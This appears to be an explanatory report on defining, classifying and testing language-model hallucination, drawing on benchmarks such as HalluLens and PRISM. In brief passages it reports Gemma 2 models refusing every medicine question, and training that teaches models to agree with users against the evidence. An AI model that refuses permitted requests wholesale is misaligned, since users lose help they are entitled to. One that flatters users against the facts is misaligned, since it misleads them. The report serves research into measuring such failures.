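# Testing language models for specific kinds of hallucination

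## What counts as hallucination and how its kinds are divided

A large language model is a program that writes text in small pieces, choosing each as a likely continuation of the words before it. People use these models to answer questions, summarise documents and hold long conversations. Sometimes a model's output includes a false or unsupported claim, written in the same tone as its correct answers. Researchers call this hallucination. In this report, the word means a statement presented as fact that neither the supplied text nor reliable evidence supports. Many researchers define it differently, and the definition used in a test determines which answers count as failures.

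A language model can draw on two sources of information when it answers. The first is its training, in which it picks up facts as well as grammar by learning to predict the next word in a very large body of text. What it can state from training alone, without documents or search, is its parametric knowledge (the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). This knowledge is limited to what the training text covers. The second source is the text available to the model when it answers, such as an article the user has pasted in, search results, or the earlier part of the conversation. Many answers mix the two, and the wording does not show which parts came from which source.

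The wording of a claim gives little indication of whether it is true, because a model learns to produce likely text, and an invented date fits into a sentence as smoothly as a real one. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied "arbitrary" facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which a model could not work out from anything else in its training data. For a model whose probabilities meet a statistical calibration condition, they proved that the chance of generating a false fact of this sort is close to the share of such facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of them occur once, roughly a fifth of what the model generates about them will be wrong, even when the training data contain no errors. The proof applies to models that have had only this initial training, and it gives no reason to expect hallucination about arithmetic or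 about facts that the data repeat. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explained that hallucination persists after later training because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model tuned to do well on tests does better by guessing.

### Four definitions and one answer

The oldest definition of hallucination in language processing compares the output with a source text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee et al., 2022) defines hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This definition suits translation and summarisation, where there is always a source. Under it, a summary that adds a true fact missing from the article still contains a hallucination.

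Once people began asking models questions without attaching a document, many researchers started judging hallucination against facts about the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) counts any discrepancy between a model's output and verifiable real-world facts as hallucination.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in the benchmark *HalluLens*, distinguish hallucination from factuality. They define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text in its input, and factuality as whether the output is true. They argue that judging truth requires an outside authority, which can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial, whereas the training data and the input give a fixed point of comparison. The two problems also have different remedies, since declining to answer when unsure reduces hallucination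 without adding knowledge, while giving the model documents adds knowledge. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, goes further and counts a factually correct statement, such as a lucky guess, as a hallucination if no training example supports it.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "hallucination" only for incorrect answers given confidently. They record replies such as "I don't know" or "I am not sure but maybe" as expressions of uncertainty, a separate outcome. They make this distinction because a false statement made without a hedge gives the reader no cue to check it.

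An example adapted from Bang and colleagues shows how the definitions differ. In December 2024, a user asks a model whose training data end in September 2023 when the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model replies that they took place in Tokyo in 2021, but Paris had hosted the games that summer. The source definition doesn't apply, because the user supplied no source. The answer is a hallucination when judged against the world, but not under the training-data definition, because it matches everything the model could have learned. It is also a hallucination under the confidence definition, though a single hedging phrase would change that. The table shows the same answer beside three variations.

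| Answer | Unfaithful to a source | False about the world | Unsupported by training data or input | Confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tokyo, 2021", without a hedge | no source | yes | no | yes |
| "I'm not sure, perhaps Tokyo, 2021" | no source | yes | no | no |
| "Paris", when the user's document puts the 2024 games on Mars and the user asks what the document says | yes | no | yes | depends on the answer key |
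| A description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist | no source | yes | yes | yes |

Only the invented bookshop gets the same verdict wherever a verdict is possible.

The working definition given at the start counts the flat Tokyo answer as a hallucination and the hedged one as a different kind of error. The Paris answer is not a hallucination under this definition, because reliable evidence supports it, but it still fails to follow the document, and a test can count that as a failure. The training-data definition is appealing but hard to apply, because outsiders can seldom inspect what a company trained its model on and have to guess (Bang and colleagues assume that the data included Wikipedia). Judging answers against evidence avoids this guess, but an answer that was correct when training ended is then grouped with invented ones unless the test separates them.

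### How researchers use the word

Definitions of hallucination already varied in 2023. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a collection of published definitions, includes entries from that year that describe output deviating from training data, confident answers that contradict the truth, and text unfaithful to the prompt.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as hallucination, so two papers can report the same hallucination rate but have counted different things. In October 2026 Kim and colleagues recorded how the term was defined in every text-based paper with "hallucination" in its title from five leading machine learning and language processing conferences, 2021 to 2025. Of the 91 papers, 32 (35%) defined it as a confident or plausible error, and 36 (40%) as any factual error, whatever confidence the model expressed. Another 19 (21%) defined it as output unfaithful to a document or context,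 and 4 (4%) as output that contradicts itself.

The same team surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before showing them any hypothesis. Of these, 23 said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, and 4 said their own work had done so.

These figures have some weaknesses. Only 24 people volunteered, and the people asking the questions favour the definition that the audit found in a minority of papers. The audit also has no category for definitions based on training data, so Kim and colleagues file *HalluLens* under "any factual error", the position that Bang and colleagues argued against. Coding the papers differently could change the exact shares a little, but the gap between 23 authors and 4 is harder to attribute to these weaknesses.

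Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose to keep the rival definitions and make each one spell out its assumptions. Suppose a passage reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, and someone who studies general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues trace the dispute to three choices that usually go unstated:

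- the reference world W, meaning whatever settles what is true (a document, a database, a chessboard);
- the view V, meaning the part of that world that the model can see;
- the conflict policy P, meaning which source wins when two disagree.

Let C(y) be the set of separate claims in an output y, and let T(x, c) be the status (true, false or unknown) of claim c for input x, given W and P. The output contains a hallucination if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y). The reply about Holmes contains a false claim if the passage is the sole authority, but not if the real world is the authority.

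This discipline is useful for test builders, but the treatment of the value "unknown" can change whether an answer counts as a hallucination. In one of their examples, a model invents a capital for Freedonia, a country from a Marx Brothers film, and adds that two million people live there. The capital is false but the population is unknown, so the population claim alone would not make the answer a hallucination under their formula. It would under the working definition above, because the model presents the claim as fact and nothing supports it.

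Liu and colleagues also want to separate hallucination from related failures. An agent that reports clicking a "Submit" button on a page that has none is hallucinating, but one that reads the page correctly and then picks a poor action has made a planning error. They also exclude incentive errors, where a model may be internally uncertain but has learned to sound sure. But the formula still covers a confident falsehood produced by bad incentives, because it is a false claim, and someone who sees only the text has no way to exclude it.

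The following distinctions are easier to observe in a test. A factual error is any false statement about the world, hedged or not. "Edison invented the telephone" is also a hallucination because it is presented as fact, while "I'm not sure, maybe Edison" is only a factual error because it expresses uncertainty. A reasoning error is a wrong step from information the model already has, as when it writes 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3. That conclusion is a false statement presented as fact, so a reasoning error can end in a hallucination. Test designers have to decide beforehand whether to count such a case under one heading or both.

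### Sorting by what the answer contradicts

The most common taxonomies classify hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. Ji and colleagues use two categories. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is neither supported nor contradicted by the source, as when a summary adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine and the article never mentions them. Extrinsic content can be true and even helpful. Bang and colleagues later kept both terms but redefined "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the training data, so the extrinsic rates reported in two papers may measure different things.

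Huang and colleagues divide hallucinations into factuality, a conflict with the world or a claim that nobody can verify, and faithfulness, a conflict with the user's instructions, the supplied text or the answer's own logic. Their subtypes and examples are these:

| Category | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality: contradiction | wrong entity | Edison developed the first practical telephone (Bell did) |
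| Factuality: contradiction | wrong relation | Edison invented the light bulb (he improved earlier designs) |
| Factuality: fabrication | unverifiable | building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger" (no record of such an animal exists) |
| Factuality: fabrication | overclaim | people widely recognise the tower's construction as the start of green architecture |
| Faithfulness | instruction inconsistency | the user wants "What is the capital of France?" in Spanish; the model answers "Paris" |
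| Faithfulness | context inconsistency | the document puts the Nile's source in the Great Lakes region; the summary puts it in mountain ranges |
| Faithfulness | logical inconsistency | 2x = 8, so x = 3 |

The two-way split is still in use, for example in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey. The scheme defines hallucination broadly enough to include the translation example, where the model does the wrong task but states nothing false or unsupported. Liu and colleagues would call this an instruction-following error.

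*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, another survey, divides hallucinations into three categories: conflicts with the user's input, with text the model generated earlier, and with established world knowledge. *Hallucination-aware Optimization for Large Language Model-empowered Communications* (2024) illustrates them with a user who asks how many times the letter "t" occurs in "Artificial Intelligence". An answer that describes the branches of AI conflicts with the input, and one that gives a number other than two conflicts with the facts. A conflict with earlier text occurs when the model contradicts something it has already written, though the newer statement may well be correct. *Drowzee* (2024), a paper on testing models for false facts, describes a conversation in which a model starts by discussing one person and switches to another.

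The categories in these schemes correspond only roughly. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Huang and colleagues merged input conflict with context conflict and added logical inconsistency to form the category of faithfulness. A single faithfulness score therefore cannot show whether a model contradicted a document it was given or its own previous answer.

### Sorting by cause, or by what corrects the error

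Some schemes classify a hallucination by its cause rather than by what it contradicts. Huang and colleagues offer one alongside their main taxonomy, dividing causes into those that arise in the data, in training and when the model answers. Training data may repeat a popular falsehood, or mention a rare disease too seldom for the model to retain what causes it. Later training on human preferences can teach a model to agree with users against the evidence. When the model answers, errors can come from randomness in word choice or from failures of reasoning. For example, a model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to answer a question that gives B and asks for A.

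Kim and colleagues sort confident errors by whether rewording the question corrects them. They call an error a semantic illusion if at least one equivalent wording gets the right answer, and a confabulation if the model remains confidently wrong under every wording tried.

These labels depend little on one another, as the claim that Edison invented the light bulb shows. It is a wrong relation between two real things when sorted by contradiction. It is an imitative falsehood, in Huang and colleagues' term, when sorted by cause, because the model copies a misconception repeated in its training data. It could be a semantic illusion for one model and a confabulation for another. Bang and colleagues would not count it as a hallucination, because part of the training data supports it.

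Sorting hallucinations by what they contradict is the easiest basis for a test, because the tester only has to compare the answer with a reference. Sorting by correction requires repeated questioning. Identifying causes is harder and usually requires a controlled experiment or access to the training data or the model's internals. Yet researchers most want to know about causes. When Kim and colleagues asked their 24 authors which dimensions matter most for categorising hallucination, 19 chose whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies it, 18 chose the origin of the error, and few chose the type of task.

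*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that labels based on contradiction also do not account for the reader. A hedged error that a reader notices and discounts can get the same label as a confident error that the reader acts on.

### Where self-contradiction and misordered events belong

Self-contradiction is best treated as a failure of consistency and scored separately from false statements. If a model gives a company's founding year as 1891 in its second reply and 1896 in its ninth, at least one of the years is wrong, but a tester can record the contradiction without finding out which. A model helping with a novel may give the heroine a brother and later describe her as an only child, though no fact about the world makes either statement false. A model can also contradict itself by correcting a mistake.

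Published schemes classify self-contradiction as conflict with earlier text or as a branch of faithfulness. It can also count as an intrinsic hallucination, because Ji and colleagues treat the dialogue history as a source. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) use eleven categories, with separate ones for contradicting the input and for contradiction within the output. They trained a model to detect and label all eleven, and it often confused these two. The two are hard to separate in a conversation anyway, since a model's earlier replies are part of the input to its next one.

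Misordered events are harder to classify. Suppose a user asks a model to put the Treaty of Versailles (1919), the founding of the League of Nations (1920) and the Wall Street crash (1929) in order, and it puts the League first. Xu and colleagues would call this a "factual inference error", a category that includes confusion between time periods and is separate from failures to recall a fact. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors in scientific peer reviews, lists "Temporal" and "Reasoning Error" separately, but puts a wrong year under "Number". Cossio's *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) has a category called "temporal disorientation".

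The borders between categories are also hard to apply in practice. The detector built by Xu and colleagues had an F1 score of only 26.87 out of 100 on factual inference errors, a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. It often classified these errors as correct text or as recall errors. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in the background knowledge of smaller models, so a larger one might do better. But their human annotators agreed only about 81% of the time when checking whether sample errors fitted their assigned categories and met some further criteria.

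Whether misplacing the League counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. It does if any false statement about the world qualifies. If only confident errors qualify, it counts only if the model didn't hedge. Neither definition identifies the cause of the error. The model may lack one of the dates, or it may have all three and fail to put them together. A knowledge screen, a separate question that first checks whether the model can supply the facts an item depends on, helps distinguish these cases. If the model dates the treaty to 1919 and the League to 1920 but still puts the League first, the error probably comes from how it used the dates, not from missing knowledge.

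## Turning a category into test items

Testing for a category such as "misordered events" requires deciding which answers belong in it and writing questions that can produce them. A sensible order is to write a definition, state a prediction, screen for knowledge, write matched pairs of items, generate fresh ones, then pilot them and check the answer key. Event ordering is a good category to practise on because a model can give the same wrong answer whether it lacks the dates or misuses them.

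### Write the definition

A definition is operational if two people can apply it separately to the same answer and reach the same verdict. For event ordering, an answer could count as a failure when all of these hold:

- the model gives a complete order and expresses no doubt about it;
- at least one pair of events is the wrong way round;
- the model gives the right date for every event in reply to separate questions.

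Scorers also need to know what to do with everything else:

- if the model declines or hedges, record an abstention;
- if it cannot date one of the events, record a knowledge failure;
- if it lists the latest event first when the user wanted the earliest first, record an instruction error;
- if reference works disagree about the order, drop the item.

The Treaty of Versailles shows why the last rule is needed. Germany and the Allies signed it in June 1919, but it took effect on 10 January 1920, the day the League of Nations came into existence. The answer key is therefore doubtful for an item that mentions only "the Treaty of Versailles". Changing the phrase to "the signing of the Treaty of Versailles" fixes the problem.

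Some categories allow rules that require very little judgement. For programming questions, *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built mainly around long conversations, counts three things: a command to install a nonexistent package, an import of a nonexistent package or function, and a call that uses an invented function or argument. One example is `pandas.read_jsonl`, which looks plausible but is not in the pandas library.

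Their general definition counts an output as a hallucination if neither the model's parametric knowledge nor the supplied documents support it, but excludes reasoning errors such as 1 + 1 = 3 as a separate kind of failure. Under this definition, a model that knows all three dates and still puts the League first has made a reasoning error, not hallucinated. Someone who wants to study misordered events as hallucinations has to drop the exclusion, or the test will have no errors to count.

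The test builder also has to choose a reference for deciding what is true. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have learned a detail somewhere else, so an answer that doesn't match a Wikipedia article may still match the training data. The objection is strongest for long answers, which cover more than a single article does. When Bang and colleagues had people check claims from such answers, the checkers could not settle about 5% of them using Wikipedia.

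### State the prediction

Before running anything, the test builder should write down which items they expect the model to fail more often, which control items to compare them with, and how large the difference has to be. For event ordering, the prediction might be that a model that can date every event in a list will fail at least 10 percentage points more often on the bare list than on the same list with the year printed beside each event.

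*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) gives some reason to expect a difference, since it found that models had trouble deciding which of two events came first even though they could date events well. If the model still does equally badly on both lists, its trouble is probably with sorting or with the answer format, since printing the years did not help. If it does well on both, the model may not make this kind of error.

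The 10-point threshold is arbitrary. The builder should choose the smallest difference that would matter in practice, then include enough items to detect it. The threshold should be set before seeing the results, because almost any set of results contains some difference that looks interesting. The prediction should also account for guessing, since a model that guesses will order two events correctly half the time and three events one time in six.

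### Screen for knowledge

Suppose a model takes 100 ordering items and fails 40. A knowledge screen, which here means asking the model for each date separately, shows that it lacks a needed date in 30 of the items.

| | Items | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model lacks a needed date | 30 | 25 | 83% |
| Model has every date | 70 | 15 | 21% |
| All items | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The ordering failure rate is 15 out of 70, or 21%. The 40% figure is higher because it also counts items where the model lacked a date, which account for 25 of the 40 failures.

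The mixture becomes a problem when someone compares two models. Suppose a newer model lacks a date in only 10 of the items and fails 8 of those, along with 19 of the other 90. Its overall failure rate is 27%, which looks like a large improvement on 40%. But its ordering failure rate is 19 out of 90, again 21%, so the newer model is missing fewer dates but is no better at putting them in order.

The screen has to run in a separate conversation. Otherwise the model can answer the ordering item by reading the dates it has just given from its context. Open questions ("In what year did...?") work better than multiple choice, which a model can pass by guessing. Asking each question in two wordings and requiring both answers to be right also helps, since Kim and colleagues showed that rewording alone can correct a confident error. The dates must be precise enough to put the events in order. Years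 are enough for events in 1919 and 1929, but two events in the same year need months or days.

Even a careful screen sorts some items wrongly. In the example, the model passed 5 of the 30 items for which it lacked a date. Some of these passes may be lucky guesses, and others may reflect knowledge that the screen missed, since a model can have learned that one war came before another without being able to date either. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) used a simpler method in one experiment and drew all its events from a pool already within the model's knowledge.

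### What a knowledge screen costs

A screen removes the items a model doesn't know, which are mostly obscure. Bang and colleagues sorted Wikipedia pages into ten levels by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely other pages link to a page. They use it as a rough guide to how often a page's content appears in training data. Every model they tested answered more questions correctly at the better-connected levels. A screened test therefore covers relatively famous facts, and its failure rate may differ from the rate on the obscure events that a historian or genealogist would ask about.

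Screening also gives each model a different set of items, which can reverse a ranking. For example, a strong model might pass the screen on 60 lists of famous events and 30 lists of obscure ones, then fail to order 6 of the famous lists and 12 of the obscure ones correctly. Its ordering failure rate would be 20% (18 of 90). A weak model might pass the screen only on the 60 famous lists and fail 9 of them, for a rate of 15%. The weak model appears to be better at ordering, but on the 60 lists that both models took, the strong model failed only 10%. Its overall rate is higher because it also passed the screen on the obscure lists, which are harder to order.

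The usual remedy is to compare models only on items that every model passes. This makes the comparison fair, but the weakest model limits which items remain, so the test skews further towards famous facts. The shared set also shrinks or changes whenever someone adds a model, so old scores need recalculating.

A second remedy is to report the screened and unscreened results together, along with the share of items each model passed. A reader can then see that one model's result fell from 40% to 21% because it lacked many dates, and that another's barely changed. Reporting results separately for famous and obscure items would also have shown the reversal described above.

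The third option is to drop the screen and print the facts in the question, so that every model gets the same items and the same information. This measures something slightly different, because the model no longer has to recall the dates while it sorts them. A model could do well with printed dates and badly from memory, as predicted for bare lists, so printed dates are better as a control than as a replacement.

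### Write matched pairs

A control item should differ from its test item only in the feature that defines the category. If the test item lists the signing of the Treaty of Versailles, the founding of the League of Nations and the Wall Street crash, the control lists the same events in the same order, with the same instruction, and adds the years. A control about three football tournaments would be useless, because a difference in failure rates could then come from the change of subject.

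Pairs also allow a more precise count. Suppose the 70 screened items each have a control and the results come out like this:

| | Control passed | Control failed |
|---|---|---|
| Test item passed | 53 | 2 |
| Test item failed | 12 | 3 |

The model failed 15 test items (21%) and 5 controls (7%), a difference of 14 points, so the prediction of at least 10 points holds in this sample. The difference comes entirely from the 14 pairs in which the model failed only one item, which was the test item in 12 pairs and the control in 2. The 3 pairs in which it failed both items are worth checking by hand, because an ambiguous event or a wrong answer key would produce the same result.

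Some features unrelated to the category, such as the order in which a question names its options, can still affect the answer. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), researchers gave models a short historical passage and asked which of two events happened second. They asked each question twice, once as "X or Y" and once as "Y or X", for 100 questions in all. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small failed more than 85% of them, far worse than guessing, and almost always gave the event that happened first. A preference for one position in the question cannot explain this result, because a model that always picked the option in the same position would get exactly half of the questions right.

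Missing knowledge is also an unlikely cause, because the passage contained everything the models needed. Some answers correctly stated which event came first, then gave that event as the answer to a question about the second. This looks like a failure to answer the question asked, but a scorer who saw only the final answers would probably have classified it as a chronology error.

### Generate fresh items

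A published test and its answers may be in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. It makes the failure rate look lower than it would be on new questions, and outsiders usually can't check for it. A test is much less exposed to contamination if someone can generate new questions for it on demand.

New event-ordering items are easy to generate. A pool of 200 dated events yields 1,313,400 different lists of three, so a program can draw new lists for every run and nobody can usefully memorise the answers. The model can still memorise the 200 dates, but that does no harm because the screen is meant to find items whose dates the model knows.

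HalluLens applies the idea on a larger scale. Bang and colleagues designed three tasks whose items a program writes afresh for each evaluation:

| Task | How the items are made | Number of items | What counts as hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreciseWikiQA | short factual questions about randomly chosen sections of Wikipedia pages | 5,000 | a wrong or unverifiable answer |
| LongWiki | questions about Wikipedia pages that need at least a paragraph to answer | 250 | a claim that Wikipedia does not support |
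| NonExistentRefusal | requests for information about things with made-up names | 8,000 with mixed names, 1,950 with names that models devised | treating the thing as real |

For PreciseWikiQA, the program starts with 44,754 Wikipedia pages and picks 500 at random from each of the ten centrality levels, which keeps the difficulty steady while the questions change. It then picks a section of each page, and a language model writes a question that can be answered from that section alone. In a separate step, a model answers the question from the section. The program discards the question if the section doesn't contain the answer or if the answer is longer than ten words. A typical question is "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?"

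Regenerating the questions changed a model's scores little, at least with 5,000 questions per set. Over three runs, the standard deviation for a given model averaged 0.64 percentage points for refusals, 1.01 for wrong answers among those attempted, and 0.56 for correct answers.

LongWiki uses only pages from the five better-connected levels, because models refuse so many questions about obscure pages that too few long answers would be left to examine. The program also has a model write a trial answer to each question and drops the question if the answer is shorter than four sentences. Bang and colleagues inspected 100 of the remaining questions and found that the reference text contained the answers to all of them and that 97 needed a paragraph-length answer.

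The PreciseWikiQA results have a problem similar to the knowledge screen's. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused 83% of the questions and got 48% of the rest wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused only 4% and got 45% of the rest wrong. Their hallucination rates on attempted questions were similar, but as a share of all 5,000 questions, Llama gave wrong answers to about 8% and GPT-4o to about 43%. GPT-4o also gave more correct answers, 53% against 9%. A model's refusals determine which questions count towards its hallucination rate, so that rate means little without the refusal rate.

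### Invent names with care

The questions in NonExistentRefusal are about things that do not exist, so the right response is always to say so or to decline. The builder doesn't need to screen for what the model knows, provided that the names really are invented. How the builder invents them matters more than one might expect.

One set contains names made by swapping words between the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as "Penapis lusitanica", and a program checks that each new name is not in the source database. For the other set, language models make up businesses, events and products, and a program searches the web to confirm that the names are unused. GPT-4o treated 66% of the mixed names as real but only 19% of the names that models had made up. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 60% and 13%. The measured rate of falling for invented things therefore depends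 heavily on which set is used. The mixed names may be more convincing because they contain pieces of real ones, but the two sets also cover different subjects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Using a language model to invent names introduces a bias, because models often recognise that the names they produced do not exist, as Bang and colleagues noticed. Mistral Nemo treated invented names as real least often when it had invented them itself, though it still did so for about 75% of them. Llama-3.1-405B, however, did worse on its own names than on those from other models. To balance out these differences, Bang and colleagues use three models from different organisations in rotation: two make up names and the third combines them. When they replaced one of the three, the ranking of the tested models stayed the same.

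### Pilot the items and check the answer key

A pilot is a small trial run on two or three models, after which the test builder reads the answers. Twenty or thirty items are usually enough to reveal an instruction that models misread or a format that the scoring program cannot parse. The builder should leave the pilot items out of the final test because they were adjusted in response to particular models' answers.

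A pilot can also reveal scores that are good for the wrong reason. In the medicine part of NonExistentRefusal, Google's two Gemma 2 models never treated an invented drug as real, because they refused to give any information about medicines. Their perfect score doesn't show whether they can tell a real drug from an invented one. A few control questions about real drugs would have revealed that they refused those too.

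The answer key needs checking too, especially if a model wrote it. For PreciseWikiQA, people compared 250 of the generated answers with the reference text and found 97.2% of them correct. At that rate, a set of 5,000 would contain about 140 wrong answers. Those errors have little effect on the score of a model that gets 45% of its attempts wrong, but they could nearly double the measured error rate of a model whose real rate is 3%.

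Some older benchmarks have reached this point. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with extended reasoning and web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with an error rate of about 3% in its answer key. If the model disagreed with every wrong answer in the key, only about 2 of the 4.9 points it lost would be its own mistakes.

Other answer keys are much worse. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Bang and colleagues examined the Llama-3.1-405B answers that the benchmark's multiple-choice scoring marked wrong, and judged that more than 200, about a quarter of the whole test, could have been factually correct. The problem was partly the scoring, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to fixed wordings and so can penalise a difference in tone, and partly the key itself. For example, one question asks in which Asian countries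 "weed" is legal, and the key says that recreational use is illegal in all of them. The question doesn't mention recreational use, and Thailand decriminalised cannabis for a time after the benchmark came out.

In the ordering example, a 3% error rate would mean about two bad keys among the 70 screened items. If the model was right on both, it failed 13 items and its ordering failure rate is 19%, not 21%. The builder should check a random sample of the passes as well as the 15 failures. Checking only the failures takes a few minutes, but it corrects the key errors that lowered the model's score and misses any that raised it.

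### PRISM: items for four sources of error

HalluLens sorts its tasks by what a model knows and what it cannot know. More ambitiously, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try in *PRISM* to write items that each expose a single cause of error. They distinguish four causes and use different material for each.

| Cause | Meaning | Example of an item | Failure rates across 24 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge error | the model has learned something wrong or outdated | the real origin of the word "gringo" | 14% to 26% |
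| Missing knowledge | the model never learned the fact | the transcript of a closed UN Security Council meeting | 6% to 18% |
| Reasoning error | the model has the facts but combines them wrongly | which of two attacks in a supplied news report killed more people | 17% to 55% |
| Instruction error | the output breaks an explicit rule | explain the calories in almonds without using a comma | 11% to 33% |

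The main way to control what an item tests is to choose where the necessary information is. For reasoning items, the question contains every premise, so a model should not fail because it lacks a fact. To test missing knowledge, Wu and colleagues used fictional things, private information, and news and research abstracts from March to November 2025, after most of the models' training data ended. They also took items from existing benchmarks.

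The original pool had 33,334 candidate items. Cleaning left 28,042. Language models then looked for supporting evidence, assigned each item a category and graded its quality, which left 14,582. Eighty human reviewers worked in two panels, one for knowledge and one for reasoning and instructions. Among other things, they checked whether the main difficulty of an item came from the cause on its label. They kept 9,448 items, 28% of the original pool.

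Models with similar average failure rates can differ by category, so anyone choosing between them would want the separate figures. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average failure rate, 13.9%, just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 14.3%. Gemini 3 Pro failed less often than Claude Opus 4.5 on reasoning (17% against 20%) and instructions (11% against 16%), but about twice as often on missing knowledge (13% against 6%). GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of all on missing knowledge but failed much more often than either on reasoning.

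Wu and colleagues also tried to change the failure rate in one category to see what happened to the others. They used a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training on worked solutions to maths problems. Its failure rate fell from 95% to 89% on PRISM's maths items, but rose from 43% to 67% on knowledge errors, from 12% to 30% on missing knowledge, and from 35% to 62% on instructions. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between stages of the model's processing. The extra training could also have damaged the model more generally, since narrow training can degrade a small model in many ways at once. The experiment covers only one model and one training set.

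### How well PRISM separates the causes

PRISM assigns its labels to questions, but the cause of an error can depend on which model is answering. A language model assigned the labels, following instructions to judge from the question alone what kind of mistake the question might provoke. One example in those instructions asks why hurricanes rotate counterclockwise in the Northern Hemisphere and has the label "knowledge error". A model that gets this wrong may have learned a false explanation, but it may equally have learned none, or know about the Coriolis effect and apply it backwards, and the label would be the same in each case.

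A knowledge screen would help here, but PRISM doesn't have one. Reviewers of its reasoning items were told to assume that models knew any background facts. This is harmless when a question supplies all its premises. Otherwise, a failure that PRISM records as a reasoning error could be due to missing knowledge, as with the 25 failures in the ordering example.

The low failure rates for missing knowledge may also be misleading. The prompts that Wu and colleagues publish for this category tell the model to reply "NO_INFO" if the answer is not in its training data, and for recent or private matters that is often the correct answer. This makes abstaining much easier than in an ordinary conversation. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o made almost no errors on PRISM's fictional items, but the August 2024 version treated 42% of invented things as real in HalluLens, where the questions contain no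 such instruction. The items and model versions also differ, but the instruction probably explains a large part of the difference in results.

Items based on recent news also go out of date. According to Fan and colleagues, GPT-5.2's training data run to the end of August 2025, a period that includes much of PRISM's "future" news. GPT-5.2 still gave the expected answer on at least 99% of these items. Either it had not learned the news, or it had and still answered "NO_INFO" because it was invited to. The score is the same in both cases. Wu and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out contamination for models whose training dates are secret.

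Two groups of items in PRISM fit their categories poorly. One includes a question about whether "afforest" has the same sense in two sentences. A wrong answer counts as a knowledge error, although the task tests understanding of language. The other includes a request to explain almonds without using commas. Using a comma breaks the rule but doesn't state anything false, so it isn't a hallucination under the working definition. PRISM's average across its four categories includes such failures at equal weight. The benchmark is still useful when each category is scored separately, particularly for reasoning, where the control over information is strongest.

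TruthfulQA supplied 471 of PRISM's 1,933 knowledge-error items, which creates two risks. Models may have trained on the questions, which have been public for years, and the original answer key has the faults that Bang and colleagues found. The reviewers may have removed the worst cases.

### Invented and obscure things compared

Fan and colleagues ran a small experiment alongside HALLUHARD that makes the most direct use of matched items in these benchmarks. Models hallucinated often in the main benchmark, and the researchers wanted to know whether the models were making things up from nothing or getting obscure facts wrong. They wrote 350 short questions in seven sets of 50. Four sets form the comparison: invented artworks, obscure artworks, invented research papers and obscure research papers. The other three cover geography, history and science, and mix invented facts with extremely obscure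 ones.

The obscure artworks were real pieces by lesser-known artists that local galleries had exhibited, and the obscure papers had fewer than 50 citations. Invented and obscure items used the same question templates, such as one for who wrote a paper and one for the year an artwork was created, so Fan and colleagues regard the type of knowledge as the only thing that varied.

Models abstained more often on the invented items and guessed more often on the obscure ones, for both artworks and papers. Extended reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain considerably more, especially on obscure items, but made the DeepSeek models abstain less.

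Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title is easy to recognise as unfamiliar because it has no consistent trace in the training data. They think an obscure title has left enough of a trace to prompt a guess, but too little to make the guess correct. This fits a finding from HalluLens, in which Bang and colleagues asked models about invented businesses and events in real places. Models treated these as real more often when the place was moderately well known than when it was famous or obscure. If the account is right, a test that uses only invented things will underestimate how often models make up details about real ones.

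But the match is looser than the shared templates suggest. Some of the sample questions that Fan and colleagues print do not follow the templates at all. One asks for the dimensions of a real artwork, while its invented counterpart asks which gallery represents the work. For papers, the question about an invented title asks for the authors, while the one about an obscure title asks for the DOI, the string of characters that identifies a publication. These details are not equally easy to guess, so if such differences occur throughout the set, they could account for part of the gap.

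The titles differ too. The invented paper is called "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials", while the real one has a long and very specific title about plasma donors who had recovered from COVID-19. A model might abstain on the first because it sounds generic or comes from a different field, even if the model can't tell whether the paper exists. In the results for mixed names, GPT-4o's rate of accepting invented things varied more than threefold between two ways of making up names. Models might likewise have accepted invented titles far more often if the titles had been assembled from pieces of real ones, which would have narrowed the gap.

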